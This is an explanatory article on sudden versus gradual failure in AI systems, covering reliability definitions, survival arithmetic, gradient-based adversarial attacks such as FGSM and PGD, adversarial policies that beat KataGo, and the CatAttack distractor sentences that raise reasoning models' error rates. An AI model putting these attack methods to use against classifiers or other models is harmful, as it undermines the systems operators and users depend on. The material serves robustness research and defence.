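# Sudden failure in AI systems from adversarial inputs and edge cases, and how it differs from gradual degradation

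## What do sudden and gradual failure mean for an AI system?

An AI system fails when it does not perform the function its users require. Reliability engineering, the study of how dependably products work over time, divides failures into sudden ones, which no one could have predicted from an earlier inspection, and gradual ones, which follow a slow change. Engineers drew this distinction for valves, relays and other hardware, but it also applies to image classifiers, self-driving vehicles, language models and AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks). Sudden failures in these systems often start from an adversarial input, which someone has chosen or altered to make the system fail, or from an edge case, a rare situation its developers did not prepare it for.

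Suppose a factory installs a program that sorts photographs of parts into sound and defective, and it initially labels 96 percent of them correctly. Its accuracy could degrade gradually, falling by half a point a month to 90 percent after a year. The program could also fail suddenly while its overall accuracy stays at 96 percent. For example, it might label a cracked part "sound" with 99 percent confidence when the photograph has an odd reflection across it, and the part would go into a machine. A weekly accuracy check would show the gradual decline for months before it became serious, but would give no warning of the sudden failure.

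### The engineering definitions

The Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers (IISE) glossary *Z94.16* defines a sudden failure as one that "could not be anticipated by prior examination". A gradual failure comes from a gradual change over time in some characteristic of the item. Engineers may be able to anticipate it through examination or monitoring, and can sometimes avoid it through preventive maintenance. These are the usual terms, and they come from the *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary (IEV)* (1990), published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets world standards for electrical equipment. The IEC published a revised *International electrotechnical vocabulary* (2015) and withdrew the 1990 edition in 2018, but glossaries such as *Z94.16* still use the older entries.

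Failures also differ in extent. A partial failure leaves the item unable to perform some of its required functions, and a complete failure leaves it unable to perform any. A failure that is both gradual and partial is a degradation failure. ISO/TR 12489, a 2013 technical report on safety systems from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls a sudden and complete failure "catalectic", after lines of verse that end a foot early. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, reproduces the definition in its *Catalectic Failure* entry. The factory's classifier could fail in any of the four combinations of speed and extent.

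| | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | One odd photograph gets a confident wrong label while the rest come out as usual | The program crashes without warning and labels nothing (catalectic failure) |
| **Gradual** | Labels for one type of part get slowly worse until they pass the agreed limit (degradation failure) | The camera lens fogs over for months until no photograph is usable |

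A failure can happen at a definite moment and still be gradual if measurements could have predicted it. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by the Norwegian reliability engineer Marvin Rausand, gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. Suppose its closing time starts at 12 seconds and increases by a tenth of a second each month. The valve fails when the time passes 15 seconds, but the failure is gradual because someone timing the valve could have predicted it two years ahead.

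Under the IEC wording, whether a failure is sudden depends on what people could have known beforehand. A company that never measures its classifier's accuracy will be surprised when customers complain, but its surprise does not make the failure sudden. The textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines sudden failure more strictly, also requiring that there be no prior degradation. If a part decays where no instrument can reach, its failure is sudden under the IEC wording but not under the textbook's. The IEC wording is more useful for AI systems because the practical issue is whether anyone could have acted in time.

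### Hazard, survival and exposure

Statisticians describe the timing of failures with two linked quantities. Let T be the step at which a system first fails, where a step might be a request, a mile or an action. The hazard h(t) is the chance of failing at step t, given no failure before it:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The chance of getting through that one step is therefore 1 − h(t), as the lecture notes *Hazard Function Models for Discrete Survival Time* (2026) put it. To get through t steps a system must get through every one of them in turn, so the survival function S(t), the chance of no failure through step t, is a product:

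S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Rodríguez, in *7.5 Discrete Time Models*, defines survival slightly differently, as reaching step t without having failed earlier, so his product stops one step sooner.

Suppose a system has a hazard of 0.001 on every request, however long it has been running. Its chance of surviving 100 requests without failure is 0.90, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is 0.37. Suppose a second system has a hazard that starts near zero and rises by two millionths with each request. Its chance of surviving 1,000 requests is also 0.37, so the two systems would look the same in a test that reported only this figure. But the second system has a 0.99 chance of surviving its first 100 requests, and once it has survived 1,000, its chance of surviving another 1,000 is 0.05, compared with 0.37 for the first system.

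ISO associates the flat hazard with catalectic failure in simple components, which stay "as good as new" until they fail. Engineers use "wear-out" to mean a hazard that rises because of processes inside the item. A rising hazard does not make individual failures foreseeable. The second system has a hazard of 0.002 at its thousandth request, but that figure can't be used to predict which request will go wrong.

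The same arithmetic works for AI agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents based on large language models chose at each step between "defer" and "claim". The analysis treats an agent's first claim as the event and estimates the hazard at each step with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. An agent that never claims still contributes information to the estimate, because it deferred at every step.

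All of this depends on choosing a sensible unit for the steps. Exposure is the amount of use over which we count failures. IISE allows cycles, time, miles or events as the unit, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds task-hours and tool calls. Its analysis of self-driving tests in California shows why a count without exposure can mislead. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies reported 479 disengagements, occasions on which a vehicle left autonomous mode. The companies rank differently by raw count than by disengagements per mile, because a company that drives more has more chances to fail.

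For many AI systems, the number of requests is a better measure of exposure to failure than hours. A classifier that sits idle overnight, for example, has no opportunity to fail. ISO/TR 12489 calls failures that depend on requests "failure due to demand" and illustrates them with a die, which has a one in six chance of landing on two however long it has been lying on the table.

### What a reliability claim needs

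*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) quotes the standard definition of reliability, which is the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specified period. Pan and colleagues conclude from this idea that any claim about an AI system requires a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence.

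Failure has to be defined beforehand, and there are at least two possible definitions for the factory's classifier. Under the first, every wrong label is a failure, so the classifier fails from its first day, and its slow decline is a rise in the probability of failure per photograph from 0.04 to 0.10 over the year. Under the second, the system fails when its monthly accuracy falls below a limit, for example 92 percent. It then has one gradual failure, after eight months, and mislabeling the photograph of the cracked part does not count as a failure. Much of the apparent conflict between "the model is reliable" and "the model failed badly on Tuesday" comes from using different definitions.

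Deciding what counts as a failure is harder with language models. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and as a success any case where the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. A user who only wants answers might score both cases the other way and so get a different failure rate from the same records.

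An operating envelope is the set of users, inputs and conditions for which the claim is meant to hold. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures and Proability*, finds the same element in the textbook definition of reliability, where the probability applies only under "given conditions". The envelope also determines who is to blame for a failure. Engineers class a failure under stresses beyond an item's stated capabilities as misuse, so if the classifier's maker has excluded photographs with reflections, the error on the cracked part counts as the factory's mistake. Narrowing the envelope is therefore an easy way to get a high reliability figure. Pan and colleagues say an envelope should specify adversarial conditions, which seems right for a service open to the public, because its operator cannot choose who sends the inputs.

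The evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring afterwards, and it goes out of date. When someone changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, Pan and colleagues propose that the operator document the change and retest whatever it affects.

### What changes when the item is a trained model

Unlike the metal in a failing bearing, the weights of a trained model, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, do not change with use unless someone updates them. When a fixed model gets worse, the cause is usually drift, a change over time in the inputs or in which answers are correct. The hardware does age, and Lin and Zhang list degraded solder joints and failing storage media among its faults. They also note that a silent memory error can corrupt a model's weights, though they attribute flipped memory bits to cosmic radiation and electromagnetic interference,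 not age. Some agents store memories or retrain themselves as they work, so their behaviour can change with use even though nothing has worn out.

The older definition of failure, the termination of an ability, fits AI systems badly. A note to the *failure* (2020) entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, excludes items that consist only of software, probably because a program with a bug never had the ability in question. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)* reproduces a definition from software engineering that works better for AI systems. It defines a failure as an event in which a system does not perform a required function within specified limits, which covers a single wrong answer from a model that is otherwise unchanged.

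Engineers call this sort of failure systematic. It occurs whenever particular conditions arise, and it stems from a fault that was already present, often since the design stage. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* page, which reproduces more of the ISO report, gives software bugs as the example: they cause failures "when the input data activate them". According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) entry, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or a similar factor can eliminate such a failure. Restarting the classifier, or replacing it with a fresh copy, will therefore not help with the reflection. A programmer can often trace a bug to a few lines and correct them, but a model's error may depend on a great many weights at once, and no complete specification lists the right answer for every photograph.

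Because every copy has the same fault, adding copies adds little safety. If two independent sensors each fail once in a hundred demands, both fail together once in ten thousand. Two identical classifiers that receive the same photograph make the same mistake, so they still fail together once in a hundred. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which can make copies less likely to fail together but does not make them independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without grounds for treating them as independent.

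AI models also tend to recover from failure differently from hardware. A burnt-out relay does not work again until someone replaces it, while a classifier that mislabels one photograph usually gets the next one right. Rausand separates intermittent failures from extended ones, and most sudden failures of AI models are intermittent. A single failure can still cause a total loss for the person whose request went wrong. Because one system can fail many times without any repair in between, the number of failures per unit of exposure is often more useful to an operator than the time to the first failure.

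If the model's faults don't change, the randomness has to come mostly from the inputs. Let p(x) be the chance that the next input is x, and q(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The hazard on the next request is the sum of p(x) × q(x) over all possible inputs. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same photograph, q(x) is either 0 or 1. If it fails on every photograph with a certain reflection, and one photograph in 10,000 has that reflection, those photographs add 0.0001 to the hazard. If the factory then moves the camera next to a window and the reflection appears in one photograph in 100, their contribution rises a hundredfold, even though the model hasn't changed. An attacker who knows an input that always makes the model fail, and can submit it at will, can raise the hazard to 1.

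When a model samples its outputs, q(x) can fall between 0 and 1. A language model that fails on a given prompt one time in 20 will succeed on ten repeats in a row only about 60 percent of the time, so Pan and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and how often all repeated trials succeed.

In the definition of sudden failure, "could not be anticipated" has to mean that no practicable examination would have revealed the failure. If it meant that no possible test could have revealed it, every failure of a fixed model would seem foreseeable when the same input always causes the same failure, because a tester could have tried that input in advance. Testers cannot try every input, since even an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^784 possible forms, or about 10^236. What is practicable changes as testing methods improve, so a failure that was sudden for one team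 may be foreseeable for a later one.

### Two senses of "sudden"

"Sudden" can also refer to two kinds of abruptness, which discussions of AI often fail to distinguish. A failure can be abrupt in time, meaning the system worked until this request and then did not, or abrupt in input, meaning a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. The margin, which is how far an input lies from the point at which the model's answer would change, relates to the second kind. Pan and colleagues also address the second kind when they ask, under the heading of robustness, whether a system under disturbance will "degrade smoothly or collapse".

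Adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to reverse a model's answer, usually cause failures that are abrupt in both senses, but either kind of abruptness can occur alone. For example, a self-driving car may meet a type of vehicle unlike anything in its training data. Its performance might decline smoothly as vehicles become less familiar, so the failure is not abrupt in the input, but the encounter still comes without notice. Some reliability models treat failure as the result of a shock, a single event that can cause failure at once. These models describe abruptness in time and need no assumption about small changes to inputs.

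The fogging lens is the reverse case. Each day's photographs are slightly duller than the last, but the labels stay correct for months. Then one morning, a barely visible increase in haze changes the label from "defective" to "sound". Although the label flips abruptly with the input, this failure is gradual by the engineering definition, because the haze built up slowly and a technician who measured it and knew the classifier's margin could have scheduled a cleaning in time.

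## Why can a tiny, deliberate change to an input reverse a model's answer?

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The inputs at which the top two scores are equal form its decision boundary. The factory's program labels photographs on one side of the boundary "defective" and those on the other side "sound". The haze on the lens flipped a label by slowly moving the photographs across this boundary. Someone who knows where the boundary lies can move a photograph across it with a much smaller change, often too faint for a person to notice.

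We can measure a photograph's margin as the gap between scores, or as the smallest change to the photograph that closes the gap. A large gap does not guarantee that this change is large. If the scores change steeply as the photograph changes, a model can be 99 percent confident about a photograph that lies very close to the boundary between two answers.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) counts an altered input as an adversarial example only if it stays within a set distance of the original and a person would still label it the same way. Researchers measure this distance in several ways, such as by the largest change to any single input value or by the straight-line length of the whole change.

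### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a classifier that computes one score from n input values:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It answers "defective" when the score is positive and "sound" when it is negative. If an attacker adds a change dᵢ to each input value, the score moves by w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ. Suppose no single change may be larger than e. Each term then contributes at most e × |wᵢ|, and the attacker can reach that maximum by raising the values with positive weights and lowering the values with negative weights. The largest possible shift is therefore

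e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

To push the score down instead of up, the attacker reverses all the signs.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each value can change by up to e = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing one value then moves the score by at most about 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 can move it by 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is e × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017.

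A photograph with a score of 0.5 will therefore keep its label under random noise of this size, because changing the label would take a shift 29 times larger than usual. The attacker's chosen change lowers the score to −0.46, so the model labels the cracked part "sound". A little over 4 brightness steps per value would be enough to change the label. An engineer who tested the photograph with a million random patterns would almost certainly see no failure.

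The attacker's advantage over chance grows with the number of input values, n. If the weights are equal in size, the advantage is √n, which is 55 for this small image and about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The advantage is smaller when a few weights dominate, and it disappears if the score depends on a single input value.

The boundary of a real neural network curves, but it is often nearly flat close to a given image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They used each model's error rate under random noise to predict how far away the nearest error would be if the boundary were flat, then searched for the nearest error they could find. The two distances were close for most of the test images. For one small image, the predicted distance was 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159, both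 much shorter than the random changes, which had a typical length of 2.22.

### How attackers search for the change

For a curved network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It lists how fast the model's loss, a measure of how badly the output fits the correct label, changes as each input value changes. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, computes the gradient once and moves every input value by e in the direction that raises the loss:

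x′ = x + e × sign(∇L(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. For a linear score, this gives exactly the worst-case change derived above. For a nonlinear network it can fail to find that change, because the gradient at the original image may not predict the loss well farther away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

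x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + a × sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

The step size is a, and the projection Π pulls any value that has moved by more than e back to the limit. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, run 50 steps, each a quarter of the limit, and repeat the search with five restarts. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, researchers turned to multi-step attacks after defenders learned to resist single-step ones by training models on attacked inputs. Resisting only the one-step method is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

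Both methods assume that the attacker knows the correct label and can compute gradients, and computing gradients normally requires a copy of the model's weights. Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, because an attacker can compute the change on a different model and hope that it also fools the target, or can search using only the target's outputs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the second kind, which generated images on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. The algorithm tried batches of candidate images and needed only the probabilities that the classifiers assigned to the labels.

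### Why models respond to changes that people ignore

The linear derivation explains how tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the score, but not why that shift is a mistake. If the part actually became sound whenever the weighted sum fell below zero, the new label would be correct. An explanation of adversarial examples also has to cover why the model's answer depends on patterns that don't affect the right answer.

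Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the problem to near-linearity: networks behave much like linear models, so small perturbations add up. This explanation is now mostly of historical interest, although the flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues found support part of it. Stevinson and colleagues found that linearity alone was not enough to make a network vulnerable. They trained small, entirely linear networks to read amounts of evidence for several classes and report the class with the most. When the middle layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Attacks succeeded when the middle layer had fewer units than there were classes.

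In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models rely on patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes their evidence, which came from training on deliberately mislabelled images. For example, a researcher alters photographs of dogs until a model classifies them as cats, labels them "cat", and does the same for other classes. A new model trained on these images, which look wrongly labelled to a person, still learns to classify ordinary photographs. The alterations must therefore carry some real information about the classes.

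Gorton and Lewis accept this result but trace the weakness to how networks store information. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as fur or a wheel, and each one corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. Networks can represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. When the network reads off the strength of feature j, it then gets

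aⱼ + the sum, over all other features i, of aᵢ × (overlap between i and j)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so the unwanted sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, with signs chosen so that all the overlaps push the same way. This is the arithmetic of the linear example again, with features in place of pixels. It would also explain the mislabelled images, since the alterations would consist of fragments of useful features.

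Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped temporarily where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, training networks to resist attacks left them with less superposition.

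Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network, so as a proxy they measured how accurately a second network could reconstruct its activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for attack-resistant versions. They also counted active features in the network's last stage, which averaged 126 for clean images, 128 under the one-step attack and 351 under PGD. This fits the idea that a strong attack works by activating many features at once, although the one-step attack hardly changed the count in that stage.

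Stevinson and colleagues also predicted the form of attacks. In their toy networks, PGD found changes that pointed in almost the same direction as those they had calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In image classifiers, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between those classes predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 in a network that had to separate ten classes with a two-unit layer.

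But that network classified only 58.7 percent of ordinary images correctly. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent and the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks could still succeed. In networks without a narrow layer, strengthening weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, so the effect does not depend on an artificial bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

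Their results on transfer help distinguish this account from that of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained toy networks from different random starting points and tried attacks made for one network on another. Only 5 percent of attacks transferred when the input features were independent of each other, compared with 98 percent when strong correlations in the data forced all the networks into the same internal arrangement. If the weakness lay wholly in the data, attacks should also have transferred well between networks trained on the same independent inputs. The two accounts are harder to tell apart for real photographs, because the data contain many correlations that could push every network towards a similar arrangement.

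Another explanation is that attacks make images unrealistic. This is hard to test with photographs because no one can define exactly which ones are realistic. Kindermans and Staats (*When adversarial examples are excusable*, 2022) therefore generated drawings of curves from a known formula and trained a network on 66 million of them to detect whether a curve crossed itself. The network was right on 98.75 percent of new drawings, but small changes to the pixels reduced its accuracy to 12.86 percent. When the attack could only bend the curve into another shape that the formula could produce, accuracy was still 94.8 percent at the most damaging setting.

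The same experiment shows why adversarial failures are so hard to foresee. Of the network's ordinary mistakes, 53 percent were on drawings very close to the true dividing line between crossing and non-crossing curves, though only 6 percent of all drawings were that close. An inspector could therefore reasonably expect trouble with a curve that almost touches itself. But the mistakes under pixel attack were spread over easy and hard drawings alike, so a drawing's difficulty gave no indication of whether an attack on it would work.

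Classifiers that resist small changes evidently still don't sort images as people do. They should if they had simply stopped using patterns that people ignore. Reznik and colleagues compared four such classifiers with 60 people, using 1,008 generated images. On images designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, its choices matched individual people's 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time. The average had to be near 50 percent, because people chose between two labels and the two classifiers always gave opposite answers. A better measure comes from 17 other resistant classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Resistant classifiers may therefore fail in other ways that people would not expect.

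### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, is a good test of whether these failures disappear once a system is skilled enough. The best programs play far better than any person, and they learn by playing against copies of themselves, so their training already includes opponents that try to beat them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights, so the attack did not use KataGo's gradients. The adversary could change KataGo's input only by making legal moves.

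The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

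The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and sometimes that estimate drops just one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search.

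Searching further ahead made KataGo only somewhat less vulnerable. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but at that setting the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the version without the passing rule. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

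The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. Training it to find a weakness in KataGo took 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo itself, and two other superhuman programs turned out to share that weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage that would lead a human professional to expect a win against anyone.

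People had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting its weakness to the cyclic attack. Its first losses to the attack were sudden failures in the engineering sense, because ordinary examination of its play had not revealed the problem. Later losses were foreseeable because testers knew what to try.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the attack.

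*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied three defences more systematically. The first was KataGo's continued training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the convolutional network. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

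| Defence | New attacker | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training (May 2024) | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
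| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that more search reduced the retrained attack's win rate against the December 2023 version to 27 percent at 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table rarely won at 4,096 visits, but it won most of its games at 512, which is still a superhuman setting for KataGo. Its training had also used less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program. The gift attack was also a new kind of attack. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then uses a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing.

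Tseng and colleagues found that they could defend against any fixed attack with few resources, but the protection did not extend to variations that a human player would handle in the same way. KataGo's developer suggested in a comment on an online version of *Beyond the Board* that this is because there are combinatorially many cyclic positions, so an adversary can settle on any one that works. The vision transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only against itself may never encounter positions where its mistake matters.

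KataGo has since moved to transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger for game analysis. I seem to find no published attacks on these networks yet. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness, so the change of design alone is a poor reason to think the weakness is gone.

### Irrelevant text and language models

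An attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, such as 8/255, the way they can change a pixel value, so attacks on language models replace or add text. Researchers have found that some added text can make models answer requests that their safety training would otherwise lead them to refuse. Changes to the text can also cause ordinary errors in tasks that the model normally does well.

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would lead models to wrong answers on any mathematics problem. In their method, CatAttack, one language model repeatedly rewrote a problem, a second tried to solve it, and a third checked the answer. To save money, they ran the search on DeepSeek V3, which was cheaper than their real target, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They started with 1,618 problems that V3 could solve and found rewrites that led it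 to wrong answers for 574. R1 also answered 114 of these incorrectly. When people checked the successful rewrites, only about 60 percent had kept the problem's original meaning, so many of the apparent failures may have been correct answers to a changed question.

The researchers then chose three additions that did not depend on the problem: advice to save a fifth of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer might be around a certain number. They added these to 225 new problems. R1's error rate was 1.5 percent without any addition and 4.5 percent with them, counting a problem as failed if any of the three led to a wrong answer. The error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose to 8 percent, 2.83 times its normal rate.

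The combined figure probably overstates the effect, because three additions give a model three chances to fail. If 1.5 percent is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts with no added text would produce at least one error 4.4 percent of the time. When each addition is counted separately, R1's errors rose 1.7 times with one, doubled with another, and did not rise with the third, apparently the sentence about cats. Rajeev and colleagues state in their abstract that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, which is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. The number of errors was also small, at about ten in 225 problems (4.5 percent).

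Their evidence that irrelevant text wastes computation is stronger. When the text was added, R1's answers were more than 1.5 times their usual length in 28 percent of cases and more than twice as long in 16.2 percent. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 26.4 and 9.9 percent. In most of these cases a user would still get the right answer, but it would take longer and cost more.

Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* describes what appears to be a later version of the study, which included Qwen 3 and Phi-4 and found increases in errors of up to 700 percent, depending on the model. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. It is still unknown whether the same sentences cause errors in the leading models of 2026. The Go results are a reason to test this directly instead of inferring it from higher average scores.

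## Why do rare but innocent inputs cause sudden failures?

The reflection that led the factory's program to pass a cracked part occurred by chance, and the program's training data contained nothing like it. An attacker has to search for an input that causes a failure, but a system that processes enough photographs, drives enough miles or answers enough questions will encounter edge cases without anyone looking for them. Edge cases have several causes, some of them outside the model.

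### Where edge cases come from

The simplest cause is a lack of training examples. If a situation appears in one photograph in 100,000, a training set of a million photographs will contain about ten examples of it. If it appears in one in ten million, the set has a 90 percent chance of containing none. A developer could reasonably ignore any single situation that rare, but a thousand different ones together account for one photograph in 10,000. A factory that takes 10,000 photographs a day would photograph one of them daily, on average.

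More data helps, but with diminishing returns. Kindermans and Staats trained a network to detect whether a drawn curve crossed itself, and varied the number of training drawings. The network was right on 89.35 percent of new drawings after training on about 33,000, on 97.95 percent after about 2 million, and on 98.75 percent after 66 million. The last increase took over 30 times as much data and removed about two-fifths of the remaining errors. They could generate as many drawings as they wanted from a formula, whereas the developer of a self-driving car has to find, stage or simulate rare traffic scenes.

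Many edge cases combine conditions that are each fairly common. Suppose heavy rain, a broken traffic light, a badly parked lorry and an officer directing traffic each occur on one journey in 50. If they are independent, all four coincide once in 6.25 million journeys, so a team could test each condition separately without ever seeing them together. But real conditions are often linked. A storm can knock out the traffic light and bring out the officer, which makes the combination more frequent.

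A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 involved a combination of this kind. A driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, it happened near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. A careful human driver might also have hit the child, so the collision alone does not show that the software failed.

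A model can also rely on a surface cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Suppose the factory photographed most of its cracked parts on a repair bench with a green mat. A classifier could then score well by detecting the mat, and testing on more photographs from the same bench would not reveal the shortcut. The classifier would fail on the first cracked part photographed on a grey conveyor belt. Ford and colleagues cite studies in which image classifiers made errors after an object shifted slightly, the brightness changed or an unrelated object appeared in the picture.

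A language model can fail on a single word that was almost absent from its training data. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and learns a set of numbers to represent each one. Developers may build the list from one collection of text and train the model on another. If a string is common in the first collection but almost absent from the second, it gets its own token, but training barely changes that token's numbers from their random starting values. Researchers call these glitch tokens. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described several in early 2023, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a frequent poster on Reddit. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat the name, it returned "distribute".

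A high average score would not reveal such a failure, but examining the model's weights can help reveal it. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo published methods for using weights to find under-trained tokens, and found them in a wide range of models. Developers can therefore now look before release for the kind of failure that users encountered suddenly in 2023.

Another odd failure appeared in 2025, when several chatbots claimed that there was a seahorse emoji and tried to print it. No such emoji exists, so they printed a fish or a horse, corrected themselves and tried again, sometimes at great length. This happened even though the question looks easy and both words are common in training text. Theia Vogel, a programmer who examined the intermediate layers of one model, suggested that the model combines "seahorse" and "emoji" as it would for an emoji that exists, but no token matches the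 result, so the final step selects something close to it.

Sometimes the model works properly and the software around it fails. This software has fixed limits on file size, waiting time and text length, and it may run normally just below a limit but stop completely just above it.

### Random errors and worst-case errors

Electronic noise in a camera changes every photograph slightly, and nobody chooses the pattern. Ford and colleagues derived a link between a model's errors under random noise and the smallest deliberate change that would make it fail:

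d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value, μ is the fraction of noisy copies of an image that the model gets wrong, and d is the straight-line distance from the clean image to the nearest error. The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The formula assumes that the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. Then only the part of the noise that points directly at the boundary matters. That part has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many values the input has. The model gets a noisy copy wrong when this part is larger than d, which has probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting that probability equal to μ and solving for d gives the formula.

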